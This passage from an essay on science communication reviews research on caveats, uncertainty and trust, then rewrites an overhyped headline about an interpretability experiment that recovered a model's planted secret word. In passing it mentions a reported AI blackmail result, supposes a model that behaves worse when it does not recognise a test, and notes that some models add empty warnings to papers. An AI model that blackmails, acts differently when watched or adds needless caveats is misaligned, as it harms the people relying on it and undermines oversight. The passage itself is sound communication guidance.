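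An effect was hard to find in the trial because the press offices had already improved. Many drafts were accurate when they arrived, which fits the wider fall in causal overstatement that Bratton and colleagues reported. The offices also accepted only 41 per cent of the suggestions for headlines and about 60 per cent of the others. Headlines on correlational studies were suitably cautious in 76 per cent of cases with the intervention and 70 per cent without it, so there was little difference to detect in the news.

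In their trial, Adams and colleagues found no sign that accurate wording reduced coverage, which gives press officers good reason to worry less about losing coverage when they word claims accurately. The trial doesn't rule out a loss, however, because the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.7 to 1.3, which would still allow coverage to fall from 55 per cent to about 46.

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), Bott, Bratton and colleagues had people read short science stories with no caveat, a general caveat about the need for more research, or a specific caveat that also explained the problem. On a 100-point scale, the general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points and the specific one by 19. Ratings of interest changed by less than half a point, and readers found the stories just as easy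 to understand.

To check whether the interest scale was sensitive enough to pick up a difference, Bott and colleagues compared stories they expected students to find appealing with duller ones. The appealing stories scored 10 points higher, while caveats again made almost no difference.

In the last experiment, they put 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom with 20 press releases. In 16 of these, they varied the strength of the headline and whether a caveat said the study could not show cause and effect. Neither affected which releases the students thought worth covering. When the students gave reasons for their decisions on releases with caveats, 17 reasons concerned the caveat and 306 concerned things like novelty and audience size. The sample was small, and experienced editors may be less patient with caveats than students.

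On social media, however, expressing uncertainty may make people less likely to share a finding. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model to score the uncertainty of over 2 million Twitter posts about research. Posts that were one standard deviation more uncertain than the user's usual got about 4 per cent fewer retweets. In a follow-up experiment, 292 people were somewhat less willing to share uncertain versions of ten posts than certain ones (a difference of 0.22 standard deviations).

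ChatGPT had written both versions, and some of the certain ones were badly overstated. One original post said a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. The certain version said the study "unequivocally" demonstrated a significant effect, and the uncertain one said the probiotic "might potentially" have one. The experiment therefore shows that an exaggerated post can beat a heavily hedged one, but not how an accurate post would have done. The hedge also took up much of a very short text, whereas Bott's caveats came at the end of a longer story.

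Science writers also worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less, but the loss appears to be small. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, on topics including climate change and immigration. Readers' prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty. Stavrova and colleagues, summarising this and similar research, describe the loss of trust as small and mostly limited to uncertainty expressed in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) covers 10,519 people, some of whom saw COVID-19 statistics with a numerical range. The range may have made the number seem slightly less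 trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source.

None of these studies involved interpretability, and a range around a statistic is different from a success rate, which is how often a method works. But the studies support giving a number where there is one. Anthropic's post about the J-space, for example, could have given one for the blackmail result instead of "some of the time".

### When caution misleads

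Bott and colleagues also tested caveats that made no sense. After a story about testosterone and empathy, some readers read that "one caveat" was increased activity in a part of the brain, which did not limit the finding. They still rated the researchers as less confident, by about 6 points. Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if readers may not follow it. But the result also means that an empty warning, like those some GPT models add when they revise a paper, can lower readers' confidence in a sound finding.

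In 2021, Bowman warned about underclaiming by researchers who want to counter hype. He argued that they often cite the failures of older, weaker language systems as if current ones still had them, and that people who believe this may be unprepared for what the newer systems can do. People can make the same mistake with interpretability findings. Anthropic reported a success rate of about a quarter for attribution graphs in early 2025. Any account of those graphs should include that rate, but it would be wrong to quote it for a method invented in late 2026.

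Too much caution can also make a warning easy to miss. Suppose researchers find that a model behaves worse when they suppress its recognition of a test, and they report only that the result "may be consistent with" some effect of testing. A developer who wants to release the model can easily ignore that. If the researchers intervened and the behaviour changed, they can say that the intervention changed it on the tested prompts. The convention in Adams's trial called for such strong verbs when the evidence was experimental.

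Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* criticises stock phrases such as "this research has not been peer reviewed", which can still leave readers too sure of a result. The most important limit of the secret-word experiment is that asking the model worked about as well, and peer review would not change that.

### Rewriting a headline

"Researchers can now read an AI's mind" is wrong in almost every word. The researchers studied one model, and what they read was a word that they had put in its instructions. They failed in more than a third of the tests. The press office could replace the headline with two sentences:

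Researchers gave an open chat model with 8 billion parameters a secret word to keep, then tried to recover the word with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that picks out patterns in the model's internal activity. The tool revealed the word in 62 per cent of 200 tests, about as often as carefully worded questions did (58 per cent). It may give safety auditors a lead, but the researchers did not test other models or secrets that nobody had planted, so a search that finds no secret would not show that a model has none.

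The facts in these sentences come from the checklist and the results:

| What readers need | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Model | "an open chat model with 8 billion parameters" |
| Method | "a sparse autoencoder", with an explanation |
| Share of cases | "62 per cent of 200 tests" |
| Comparison with a simpler method | "about as often as carefully worded questions" |
| What the researchers did not test | Other models, and secrets nobody had planted |
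| What follows for safety | A possible lead for auditors, but no proof that a model is hiding nothing |

"About as often" is deliberate, because a difference of 8 tests in 200 could easily be chance. The method found the right word 124 times out of 200, which random labels would almost never have done, so "revealed" is justified and a hedge like "preliminary research suggests that it may be possible to identify certain patterns" would understate the result.

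An accurate and fairly interesting headline for the story would be "Tool finds chatbot's secret word in 62% of tests, about as often as asking". An editor short of space will probably cut the second sentence of the summary, which would leave readers with the success rate and the comparison but not the warning about a search that finds nothing. The press office could put the warning in a quotation from one of the researchers, since Adams and colleagues think journalists are more likely to keep a caveat if it is quoted.
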